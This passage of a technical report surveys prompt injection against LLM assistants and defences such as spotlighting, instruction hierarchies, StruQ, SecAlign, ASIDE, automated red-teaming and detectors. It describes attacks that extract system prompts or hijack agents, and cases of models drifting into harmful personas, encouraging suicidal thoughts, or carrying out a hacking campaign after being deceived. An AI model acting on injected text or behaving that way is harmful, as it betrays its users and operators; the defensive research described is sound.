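Zoppi Serpa and colleagues caution that a success shows a model put a user's request above an explicit system instruction at least once, while a failure shows only that these attempts didn't work. The code was meaningless, so a model might guard a credit card number better. The study also can't rank the techniques, because each model left the test after its first disclosure and later techniques were tested only on models that had resisted the earlier ones.

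The findings agree with an earlier study of custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up largely by writing instructions. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues report that Ogundoyin and colleagues examined 14,904 custom GPTs in 2025 and found that 92.2% could be made to reveal their system prompts. Only vulnerability to role-play attacks was more common.

### Personas displaced by retrieved text

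In all of these tests, the contrary text came from the other party to the conversation. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues explicitly excluded retrieval and indirect injection, so their figures don't measure how likely a planted review is to override the Robin persona.

Two cases described earlier show that retrieved text can override a persona set by a prompt. A documentation chatbot took on the persona of a gerbil after a search returned an unrelated example, and in tests by Greshake's team, an assistant went back to talking like a pirate when it looked up a planted memory. Neither case shows how often this happens. The gerbil case is more informative about personas because nobody wrote the passage as an attack or addressed it to the chatbot. The passage described a character vividly, and little else in the prompt was relevant to the question.

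Retrieved text should influence a persona less than a user's messages do, because developers train models not to follow instructions in it. But an attack through retrieved text can come without any sign of hostility from the user, and the same planted passage can be retrieved in thousands of conversations. A shop that defends its persona well against rude customers may never have tested it against text in the shop's own product reviews.

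### Characters that come from training

Developers can also build a character into a model's weights. The default assistant that answers when there is no system prompt is one such character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a method for training characters into models and compared the results with prompted personas. They trained three small open models to take on 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately malicious ones.

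The method starts with about ten first-person statements describing the character. A larger model answers a set of questions with those statements in its prompt, and the small model answers the same questions without them. Training then makes the small model prefer the larger model's answers to its own. In a second stage, the small model writes about its own character and holds conversations with itself, and the researchers train it on 12,000 of these texts. After that, the small model shows the character without a persona prompt.

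To test how deep the character went, the researchers gave the models 500 ordinary prompts and added one of eight instructions to drop any role-play. A classifier then judged which of the 11 characters each answer resembled. Personas set by a system prompt were particularly fragile, often giving way to the usual helpful assistant. Steering, which adds a direction to the model's hidden states as it runs, held up much better on two models but poorly on the third. The trained characters held up best on average.

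In another test, the original model wrote the first answer in its normal voice and the trained model had to continue. The F1 scores below are for recognising the right character in the continuation.

| Model | First stage of training only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The trained models mostly returned to their character even though the text they were given was written in a different one. In terms of the two-character example, training had raised the character's starting odds enough that contrary text did not outweigh them.

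The evidence is limited because all the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and the judges were also models. Eight fixed instructions are also a much easier test than an attacker who keeps adjusting their approach. A durable persona is not always desirable, since the same process produced both the malicious character and the loving one.

Habits that training leaves by accident are durable in the same way. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), a study of such habits, reports tests of Claude models with and without the long system prompts that Anthropic publishes for them. The prompts greatly reduced the unwanted behaviour but did not eliminate it. A system prompt therefore strongly influences a model but does not remove the habits it suppresses.

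### How trained characters drift

Training doesn't remove the other characters a model can play. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes models' traits as "highly fluid" and cites two public examples. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on an alter ego called Sydney, which declared its love for users and threatened blackmail. More recently, xAI's Grok briefly called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments.

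A persona vector is a direction in a model's hidden states that corresponds to a trait. Researchers find one by prompting the model to show the trait and then to suppress it, and comparing the hidden states. *Persona vectors* covers evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Movement along these directions can reveal a change of personality while a model is in use. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), adding a trait's direction to the hidden states brings out the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. The directions also predict changes that later training causes by accident, as when a model trained to write insecure code becomes malicious in general. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that such directions develop throughout the first stage of training, mostly early on. The model therefore represents the traits that a persona like Max draws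 on before anyone has trained it to be an assistant.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction in a model's hidden states that corresponds to the assistant. They had three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average hidden state for each role. The Assistant Axis is the average for the default assistant minus the average for the roles the models fully adopted. A model's position along this axis measures how close it is to its trained character.

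They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects, with no system prompt and no attack. The models stayed near the assistant's usual position when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. In one simulated conversation with a user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

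This drift was less gradual than the drift Li and colleagues measured. The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's next position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its last reply. A practical question tends to bring the model back toward the assistant persona, while a demand that it describe its inner life tends to move it away. Earlier messages still matter indirectly because they influence the latest one.

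People could also use a prompt to displace the trained assistant on purpose. When a prompt cast the models as characters likely to go along with harmful requests, 65.3% to 88.5% of their answers were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without the characters. Models playing an angel were about as far along the axis from the assistant as models playing a demon, but gave fewer harmful answers. Still, answers near the assistant's end of the axis were very rarely harmful. Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to their default character.

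Their remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum for the model's position on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is a hidden state, v is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is the minimum. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 4. A hidden state at position 6 does not move, because min(6 − 4, 0) is 0. One at position 1 moves up by 3, to position 4. With the minimum near the assistant's typical position, capping reduced harmful answers to the role-play prompts by nearly 60% in two models, without lowering their overall scores on four tests of ability.

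That is a large reduction, but it leaves about two-fifths of the harmful answers. The method also requires access to the model's hidden states, which a shop that rents a closed model doesn't have. It protects the provider's default assistant rather than the developer's persona. It might do little for Robin, who is already close to the default, and it could hinder a game company that wants a convincing pirate.

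### Why a persona cannot control access

Authentication means establishing who someone is, and access control means deciding what that person may see or do. A developer could try to do both inside a persona, by instructing Robin to discuss an order only with its owner and to issue refunds only to customers a manager has approved. The model would then have to determine identity and approval from text that an attacker could have written.

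Models do accept false claims of this kind. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues list an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which hackers persuaded the coding agent Claude Code that it was working for a legitimate security firm. The agent then carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign. Adding a password to the prompt does not solve the problem, because the model needs access to the password to check it and may reveal it.

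Whether a model keeps to its persona depends on the wording of the request, the rest of the conversation and partly on chance, whereas a database permission applies the same way however the request is worded. An attacker whose first attempt fails can usually try again. Training a character into the model makes a bad answer less likely, but the outcome is still probabilistic.

A persona also cannot prove the assistant's own identity. Anyone who gets hold of Robin's system prompt can run a copy with the same name and manner, so another company's agent cannot tell from the name "Robin" who sent a message. Proof has to come from outside the text, for example from a cryptographic key that the model never sees.

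Zoppi Serpa and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on a persona or policy in the system prompt for any behaviour that matters, and to run fixed checks before any action with consequences. They cite a 2023 case in which a customer told a Chevrolet dealership's sales chatbot to agree to everything, and the chatbot then accepted an offer of one dollar for a new Tahoe. Ordinary code that compared the offer with the list price would have rejected it, regardless of the chatbot's persona.

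In the shoe shop, the website's login should determine whose orders the software retrieves, and the refund tool should check the returns policy and any approval itself. The system prompt can then set Robin's name, tone and choice of subjects, where a lapse would be embarrassing but do little harm. If a customer talks Robin out of character, the assistant may become ruder, but the software will still retrieve only that customer's orders.

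## Marking retrieved text and training models to ignore commands in it

Checks in the shop's software limit the damage when a stranger's text gets Robin to misbehave. Developers also try to prevent the misbehaviour by helping the model tell data from instructions. The simplest way is to mark the data in the prompt, which any developer can do. Stronger methods change the model, so only those who control its weights can use them.

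### Marks in the prompt

In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft propose three ways of marking retrieved text, which they call spotlighting. In all three, software marks the text before the model reads it, and the system prompt explains the marks and tells the model not to obey any instructions in the marked text. Delimiters show where the text begins and ends. Datamarking puts a symbol between the words, so the marks run throughout the text. Encoding rewrites the whole text in another notation, such as base64, which capable models can read.

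Another technique, sandwiching, leaves the text alone and repeats the user's request after it. The last instruction the model reads is then a genuine one. Here is each technique applied to a sentence from a review:

| Technique | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| None | These boots run small. |
| Delimiters | «These boots run small.» |
| Datamarking | These^boots^run^small. |
| Encoding | VGhlc2UgYm9vdHMgcnVuIHNtYWxsLg== |
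| Sandwiching | These boots run small. The customer's question was: which size should I order? |

Hines and colleagues tested spotlighting on OpenAI models from 2023, using 1,000 documents that each contained a command to reply with one particular word. When asked to summarise the documents, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied with just that word more than half the time. A warning in the system prompt barely helped. Adding delimiters roughly halved the attack success rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. When the model was asked to answer questions about the documents, the rate was 8% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

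Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding lowered them sharply because the model made mistakes decoding the text, although GPT-4 handled encoded text adequately on most of the tests.

Hines and colleagues advise against delimiters, since an attacker who learns which symbols the developer uses can type them too. For datamarking, they suggest choosing a new random mark for every request. If the mark has k characters drawn from a set of N, an attacker's chance of guessing it is 1/Nᵏ. With five characters from a set of 20, the chance is one in 3.2 million.

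Keeping the mark secret prevents attackers from forging it, but the model may still obey a command in correctly marked text. Hines and colleagues compare spotlighting to old telephone networks, which sent control signals and voices down the same line at different frequencies. This prevented accidental interference, but people who could reproduce the control tones still made free calls.

It is also unclear how much the marks help the model identify who wrote the text. Google researchers tried a version that inserted marks into emails every eight characters. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it worked mainly by changing how the software split the injected command into tokens. The marks may therefore have made the command harder to recognise without making its source clearer.

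More recent results are less encouraging. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested delimiters and sandwiching on agents built on two small open models. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks such as banking and booking travel. The attack success rates below are averages over five kinds of prewritten attack, and the last column shows how many of 97 tasks the agent completed without an attack.

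| Model | Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 33.3% | 60 |
| Qwen3-4B | Delimiters | 29.1% | 56 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sandwiching | 17.1% | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 13.5% | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Delimiters | 11.0% | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sandwiching | 6.6% | 35 |

Sandwiching helped more than delimiters and had smaller drawbacks. It also raised the share of tasks that the Qwen agent completed under attack, from 44.5% to 49.1%. Delimiters made almost no difference to the Qwen agent against planted text that imitated the format of a chat. However, delimiters are the form of spotlighting that its inventors advised against, so we can infer little from these results about how well datamarking or encoding would work on current models.

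### Training a model to rank its instructions

Marking retrieved text relies on how the model already treats instructions in a prompt, which training can change. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize the system prompt over the user's messages, and those messages over text from tools.

A model that ignored every lower-ranking instruction would be of little use. Robin should answer in Spanish if a customer asks, because the request does not conflict with the system prompt. The researchers therefore used two kinds of training example.

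For compatible instructions, "The Instruction Hierarchy" used a model to split a request into parts, such as writing a poem, using Spanish and keeping to 20 lines. The paper put these parts at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, the paper trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one, or to refuse if it could not otherwise proceed.

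They treated every instruction in a retrieved web page as conflicting. To produce training examples, they trained a second model to insert instructions into search results, and then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if those instructions weren't there. Treating every instruction as conflicting is a simplification, since users sometimes want an agent to follow the steps on a page.

The trained model resisted attacks better than a comparison model in all the main tests, by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of its training, including injections through tools other than the browser. Only describing the hierarchy in the system prompt worked much less well. The trained model did about as well as the comparison model on tests of general ability, but it was more likely to refuse harmless questions about the system prompt and harmless requests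 worded like jailbreaks.

These results are from 2024, and models trained on a hierarchy still vary widely in how well they resist attacks. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss-20b on an instruction hierarchy, but when Lipeng He and colleagues tested an agent built on it, prewritten attacks succeeded 47.3% of the time. Ye's team also found that in this model, among others, a tool tag made little difference to how strongly user-style text registered as the user's, so hierarchy training doesn't always stop a model from relying heavily on style.

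Hierarchy training also makes it more important to tag text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that the training increases the influence of any text with a privileged tag. If the shop pastes reviews into the customer's message, the training may increase the reviews' influence rather than reduce it.

A later paper, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), describes a finer ranking with five levels. Its training method accounts for the severity of each violation, treating violations at the top as more serious than those at the bottom.

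### Separators that outsiders cannot forge

Parameterised queries protect databases by keeping commands and data apart. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tried to do something similar for LLMs. The application supplies its instructions and data separately. The front end, which is ordinary software, joins them with separators made from reserved tokens and deletes anything in the data that could pass for a separator.

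An outsider therefore cannot forge the boundary. But the model still reads a single sequence, so it has to learn to take instructions only from the part before the separator. StruQ trains it on a mixture of ordinary examples and examples with an extra instruction in the data, and in both cases the correct answer is the response to the genuine instruction. This half of StruQ is learned behavior that can fail, whereas the database's protection is enforced by its design.

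With StruQ, each handwritten attack succeeded less than 2% of the time. In tests of automated attacks on a Llama model, one in which another language model kept rewriting the planted text succeeded 9% of the time, down from 97% without StruQ. Another, which used the Llama model's internal calculations to improve the text, still succeeded 58% of the time, also down from 97%. The model's general usefulness fell little or not at all.

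### Teaching the wrong answer as well as the right one

Sizhe Chen led both StruQ and *SecAlign*, a follow-up that tried to close this gap (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024). *SecAlign* argues that StruQ is weak because its training makes the right answer more likely but never shows the model a wrong one. A model has so many possible answers that making one more likely does little to rule out any other. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible answers of just ten tokens.

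SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of answers. In one of the researchers' examples, the instruction asks for a Python function, and the data specifies that it should determine whether a number is prime. The data also contains a stray question about whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred answer is the code, and the rejected answer says that dinosaurs are extinct.

Software can build these examples, so nobody has to write or grade them. It takes two entries from a public collection of instructions and answers, and adds the second entry's instruction to the first entry's data. The first entry's answer becomes the preferred answer, and the second entry's answer becomes the rejected one.

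Training then adjusts the model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here x is the input with the planted instruction, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability the same model assigned to it before this training. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely an answer has become. The constant β, which the researchers set to 0.1, scales the two changes. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between them into a number between 0 and 1.

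At the start, neither answer's probability has changed, so both fractions are 1 and their logarithms are 0. Since σ(0) = 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training then makes the rejected answer about 500 million times less likely without changing the preferred answer's probability, the logarithm of the rejected answer's fraction falls to about −20. The value in the outer brackets becomes 0.1 × 20 = 2. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, the loss falls to about 0.13.

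Making the preferred answer more likely would also reduce the loss. The comparison with the earlier model keeps training from changing the model too much. Models trained with a simpler formula that omits this comparison tend to produce incoherent text.

The table shows the success rate of the strongest of three automated attacks, in which the attacker had full access to the model.

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
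|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

SecAlign also protected against attacks much more sophisticated than the simple injections in its training examples. Handwritten attacks never succeeded, and neither model lost any general usefulness. But the tests used just 208 short tasks without tools, and checked only whether the answer began with one particular word.

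In AgentDojo tests by Lipeng He and colleagues, an improved version, Meta-SecAlign, lowered the success rate of prewritten attacks on a Llama 3.1 8B agent from 13.5% to 0.8%. But when there was no attack, the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 39 for the original model, a loss of ability that the general test did not detect. An automated attacker allowed up to 248 attempts at each of 40 tasks succeeded on five of them against Meta-SecAlign and seven against the original model. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past several of the defences in this section with adaptive attacks, which a later section covers.

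Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained on an instruction hierarchy, and found that a simple handwritten attack succeeded 1% of the time. But in tests by Geng's team, the same model followed the system's formatting rule less than half of the time when it conflicted with the user's. Ignoring a crude command in a tool's output seems to be easier for a model than ranking two reasonable instructions.

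### Giving data tokens a different representation

A model first converts each token to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. In an ordinary model, the word "refund" has the same embedding in the system prompt as in a review, so the model has to use context to tell the two apart. *ASIDE* changes the embedding depending on where the token comes from.

The method splits each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by 90 degrees, while instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. The rotation turns (a, b) into (−b, a), so (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3). The new pair still has length 5 but is at right angles to the old one, since 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0. Each token's embedding therefore indicates to the model whether the token is data. The application selects which tokens to rotate, so nothing an attacker writes in a review can change its status as data.

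A model needs further training to make use of the rotation. The researchers trained six open models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on about 52,000 ordinary instructions and answers, none of which contained an attack. For comparison, they gave the same training to models that used separators and an explanatory prompt instead of the rotation. ASIDE raised the separation score, the share of misplaced requests that a model ignores, by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points. General usefulness stayed about the same.

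ASIDE also reduced attacks, though less consistently. Averaged over the six models, the success rate of indirect injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of text tasks and from 45.6% to 28.1% on a set of attacks taken from the StruQ research. On the second set, Llama 2 7B barely improved (44.3% to 43.7%). These rates are higher than SecAlign's, but ASIDE's models were not trained on any attacks. Since the two methods change different things, a developer could combine them.

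An earlier method, ISE, added a learned vector to each data token's embedding instead of rotating it, with little or no benefit on average. A classifier could tell data from instructions perfectly in the first layer of an ISE model, but in later layers it did hardly better than on an ordinary model. The distinction lasted better with ASIDE, which may be why rotation works better than addition.

To test whether the rotation caused the improvement, the researchers also took a model trained with ASIDE and gave the tokens of the injected request ordinary instruction embeddings, leaving the words unchanged. The model then followed the request almost twice as often. Owain Mogford had looked for similar causal evidence for the role confusion theory by changing hidden states, but his results were inconclusive. The ASIDE result shows that changing only how the text's source is represented can change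 whether a model obeys it, at least in a model trained to use that information.

ASIDE has so far handled only single requests with two kinds of text. A conversation with Robin includes text from the developer and the customer, retrieved passages, and the model's own earlier answers. The ASIDE paper suggests using further rotations for further levels but leaves this to later work.

### Training against an automated attacker

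SecAlign and the instruction hierarchy trained models on examples of attacks. Companies have since expanded this by training one model to attack another. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described an automated attacker that looked for weaknesses in the company's browser agent. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) introduced a stronger attacker.

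OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an attacker model, by self-play against a varied group of defending models that learn at the same time. Each exercise specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as the body of an email or part of a web page, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red earns a reward when the attack succeeds. A defender earns one for resisting the attack and still completing its original task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find better attacks to keep earning rewards.

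GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios it had not trained on, while human testers succeeded in 13%. OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to sell an expensive item for 50 cents, order another worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

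OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The main version, GPT-5.6 Sol, followed only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a technique that imitates a model's own reasoning. It succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that the training did not affect the model's normal abilities, but gives no figures in the announcement.

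Prompt injections hidden in outside content still succeeded against Sol 3.77% of the time, about 75 times the rate for direct injections, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

The next model narrowed that gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the share of indirect attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of attacks in tests of the instruction hierarchy, where a user tries to override the system or the developer.

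These figures are averages over individual attempts, so they don't show how often a determined attacker would succeed. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. But the chance probably varies between scenarios. The average would also be 0.21% if attacks always worked in one scenario out of 476 and never in the others, and an attacker who found that scenario would succeed every time.

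The attacker in these tests, GPT-Red, was also OpenAI's own, and OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra using the same approach. The results show that the training worked against that kind of attacker, but others may use techniques that GPT-Red doesn't. In external tests, covered in a later section, attackers with several attempts did better. TechRepublic notes that the GPT-5.6 percentages do not give the probability of a breach in a real product, and the same is true of these.

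### When more attacks give less protection

An automated attacker may succeed often but use only a few techniques. Lipeng He and colleagues studied how training on such an attacker's results affects a model. They ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks and kept every attack that worked. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 attacks, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

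They then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that were in neither collection, two of which kept adjusting to the model. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection did worse. The most successful kind of attack worked against it on 19 of 40 test tasks, compared with 11 for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a Llama model and with a second training method, in which the model copies recorded actions instead of learning from its own attempts. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked. The last column shows results for a third attack tool, which the researchers built.

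| Model and training method | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, own attempts | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, recorded actions | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, own attempts | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recorded actions | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith had collected more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models, yet the agents trained on its attacks did worse in three of the four comparisons. Only the first gap is large, and the others are one or two tasks. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The rates are therefore higher than they would be on typical tasks. Both agents in each comparison were trained, so the results do not show that training on PISmith's attacks is worse than no training.

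The researchers attribute this to repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it can keep earning rewards by using the same trick on other tasks. Both tools have safeguards that encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their tool could satisfy its safeguard by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

To check this, Lipeng He's team had a language model describe the technique behind each attack. They then measured how well the techniques in a collection accounted for attacks from a separate set, on a scale from 0 to 1. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped rising early. The third tool, part of a system called PIPETTE, reached about 0.6. It earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique not yet in its collection.

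PIPETTE's collection was also the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, and agents trained on it did best in all four comparisons. Training on many attacks therefore does no harm as long as they are varied. The researchers do not claim that repetition is the only cause of the gap between the other two tools. The model that graded the techniques was not checked against human judgement, and the collections differed in other ways.

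The findings fit the view of Ye and colleagues that current defences rely on remembering attacks rather than on recognising where text comes from.

Training on attacks also made some agents much less useful. With no attack present, the original Llama model completed 39 of 97 tasks. After it was trained to copy recorded actions, using attacks from RL-Hammer or PISmith, it completed only 15 or 16. Some of its resistance may have come from doing less, since an agent that stops working whenever a page looks suspicious is hard to hijack.

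PIPETTE's own training method is meant to avoid this. Before each action, the agent checks whether the latest data contains an instruction and whether the action serves the user's request. The training also gives feedback on individual tokens, favouring those the model would be more likely to write if told to ignore the planted text than if told to obey it. With this method, Llama completed 40 tasks and Qwen3-4B completed 63, compared with 60 for the original Qwen3-4B.

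The method also worked well on larger models. Against an automated attacker with up to 248 attempts per task, it cut the attacker's success rate from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% on gpt-oss-20b. The attacker was a small model, so a stronger one might do better.

PIPETTE collects its attacks before defensive training begins, so it can't find weaknesses that exist only in the trained agent. GPT-Red's self-play avoids this problem for the defenders that train alongside it. OpenAI says self-play also forces GPT-Red to find more diverse attacks, but has not published a measure of how diverse they are.

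## Filters and application designs that limit injected instructions

Even well-trained models follow some injected commands, so developers also put safeguards around the model. Detectors are meant to find and block these commands. Other designs limit what a command can do if it gets through.

### Detectors and false alarms

A typical detector is a small model that reads a retrieved passage and classifies it as harmless or injected. Its recall is the share of injected passages it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless passages it flags.

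Even a low false alarm rate causes trouble when attacks are rare. Suppose one passage in 10,000 contains an injected command, and a detector has 99% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. The probability that a flagged passage really is injected is

P(injected | flagged) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.01

If 100 of a million passages were injected, the detector would flag 99 of them along with 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the passages it flagged would be injected.

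Injections may be rarer than that on the open web. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that confirmed injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one in 100,000. At that rate, about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. The proportion would be higher in a small collection under deliberate attack.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the application handles flagged passages. Paying staff to check 10,000 alarms to find 99 attacks would be too expensive for any shop. Having software drop every flagged passage is cheaper, but if the search retrieves five passages per question, about 5% of questions will lose at least one genuine passage (1 − 0.99⁵). Losing a review hardly matters, but if the detector wrongly flags the shop's only paragraph on returns as a command, Robin can't answer questions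 about returns.

Rai built a detector for RAG. It reads the user's question together with the retrieved text, because the same sentence can be harmless in one context and an attack in another. An instruction to delete all previous output is normal in a manual for disk software but suspicious in a news article. The detector has about half a billion parameters, so it can run on a company's own hardware. A larger model wrote and labelled 5,233 training and test examples. A second large model labelled them independently, and their labels matched on 95% of the examples.

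The table compares it with four detectors that read only the retrieved text. The last column gives the share of 120 pairs of examples in which the detector got both examples right. The examples in each pair share a sentence that is harmless in one and an attack in the other.

| Detector | Recall | False alarms | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword patterns | 68.8% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% | 54.2% |
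| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 90.0% | 69.0% | 9.2% |
| Rai's detector | 99.4% | 2.6% | 75.0% |

Prompt-Guard has high recall mainly because it flags most things. Rai's detector does much better, but its test examples came from the same generator as its training examples, and Rai did not test it against attackers who adapt to it. Reading the question also helped less than the design suggests. With the question left blank, the detector still had 98.7% recall and a 3.8% false alarm rate, so the question matters mostly in ambiguous cases. If one passage in 10,000 were injected, only about one alarm in 260 would be real, even at a 2.6% false alarm rate.

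The detector detects almost no knowledge poisoning. It flagged two of 300 false passages from the PoisonedRAG study. Rai regards such passages as outside the detector's purpose because they contain no instructions.

Developers can also filter text at several points. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) tests three layers on a customer-support chatbot. The first screens the user's message. The second tags each piece of text with its source and scans retrieved passages. The third checks the answer before the user sees it, for example to see whether it repeats the system prompt. Averaged over three models, direct and indirect attacks succeeded 71.4% of the time with no defence, 38.6% with the best single layer and 11.3% with all three.

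The full system also blocked or altered 4.8% of harmless questions. This is puzzling because the second and third layers alone stopped 7.4%, and adding a filter should not let more questions through. The test set had only 284 attacks and 224 harmless questions, and the study assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the defence.

### Checking whether the data changed the task

Other detectors run a model on the text and check its output. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) starts from an older method called known-answer detection, in which the software asks a separate model to repeat a random secret key and ignore the retrieved passage that follows. If the model repeats the key, the passage probably contains no instruction. Otherwise, the model has probably followed an instruction in the passage, and the software rejects the passage.

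This test misses an injection if the separate model doesn't follow it. Liu and colleagues therefore trained that model to be more susceptible to injection than an ordinary one. Their training alternates between finding injections that the detector misses and adjusting the detector to catch them. In tests with nine existing kinds of attack, their detector, DataSentinel, had almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of injected texts. Known-answer detection with an ordinary model had false alarm rates of up to 10% and missed up to 21% of injected texts.

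DataSentinel checks for a change of task, so it works less well when the injected text keeps the task the same and changes only the answer.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checks what an agent is about to do. Suppose a customer asks Robin to summarise some reviews, and Robin then tries to issue a refund. MELON runs the model again on the same reviews, with the customer's request replaced by a neutral one that needs no tools. If the model tries to issue a refund again, the instruction must have come from the reviews, and MELON raises an alarm. If the customer had asked for the refund, the model would have had no reason to issue one in the second run.

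MELON compares only tool calls, because two runs may word their answers differently even when both follow the same injected command. It raises an alarm only if a call in the real run matches one in the second run, so an injection that affects only the second run doesn't interrupt the user's task. On the AgentDojo benchmark, MELON combined with a prompt-based defence lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 0.32%, and the agent still completed 68.7% of users' tasks.

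The second run adds computation to every step. A planted review that only distorts the summary triggers no alarm. MELON would probably also raise a false alarm when a user wants the agent to follow a document, such as a to-do list in an email, since both runs would then make the same calls.

Both methods did well in their developers' tests, but detectors have generally done much worse against attackers who know about them, as the next section describes.

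### Designs that assume some injections will succeed

A detector has to recognise an attack to stop it. An application can instead be built so that an injected instruction can do little even if nobody notices it. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) base this approach on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They describe six patterns that apply this principle to different degrees.

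| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, since the model doesn't read it |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any outside text | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for its own document |
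| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads outside text | Change what the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program that handles the outside text | Change the data in the program |
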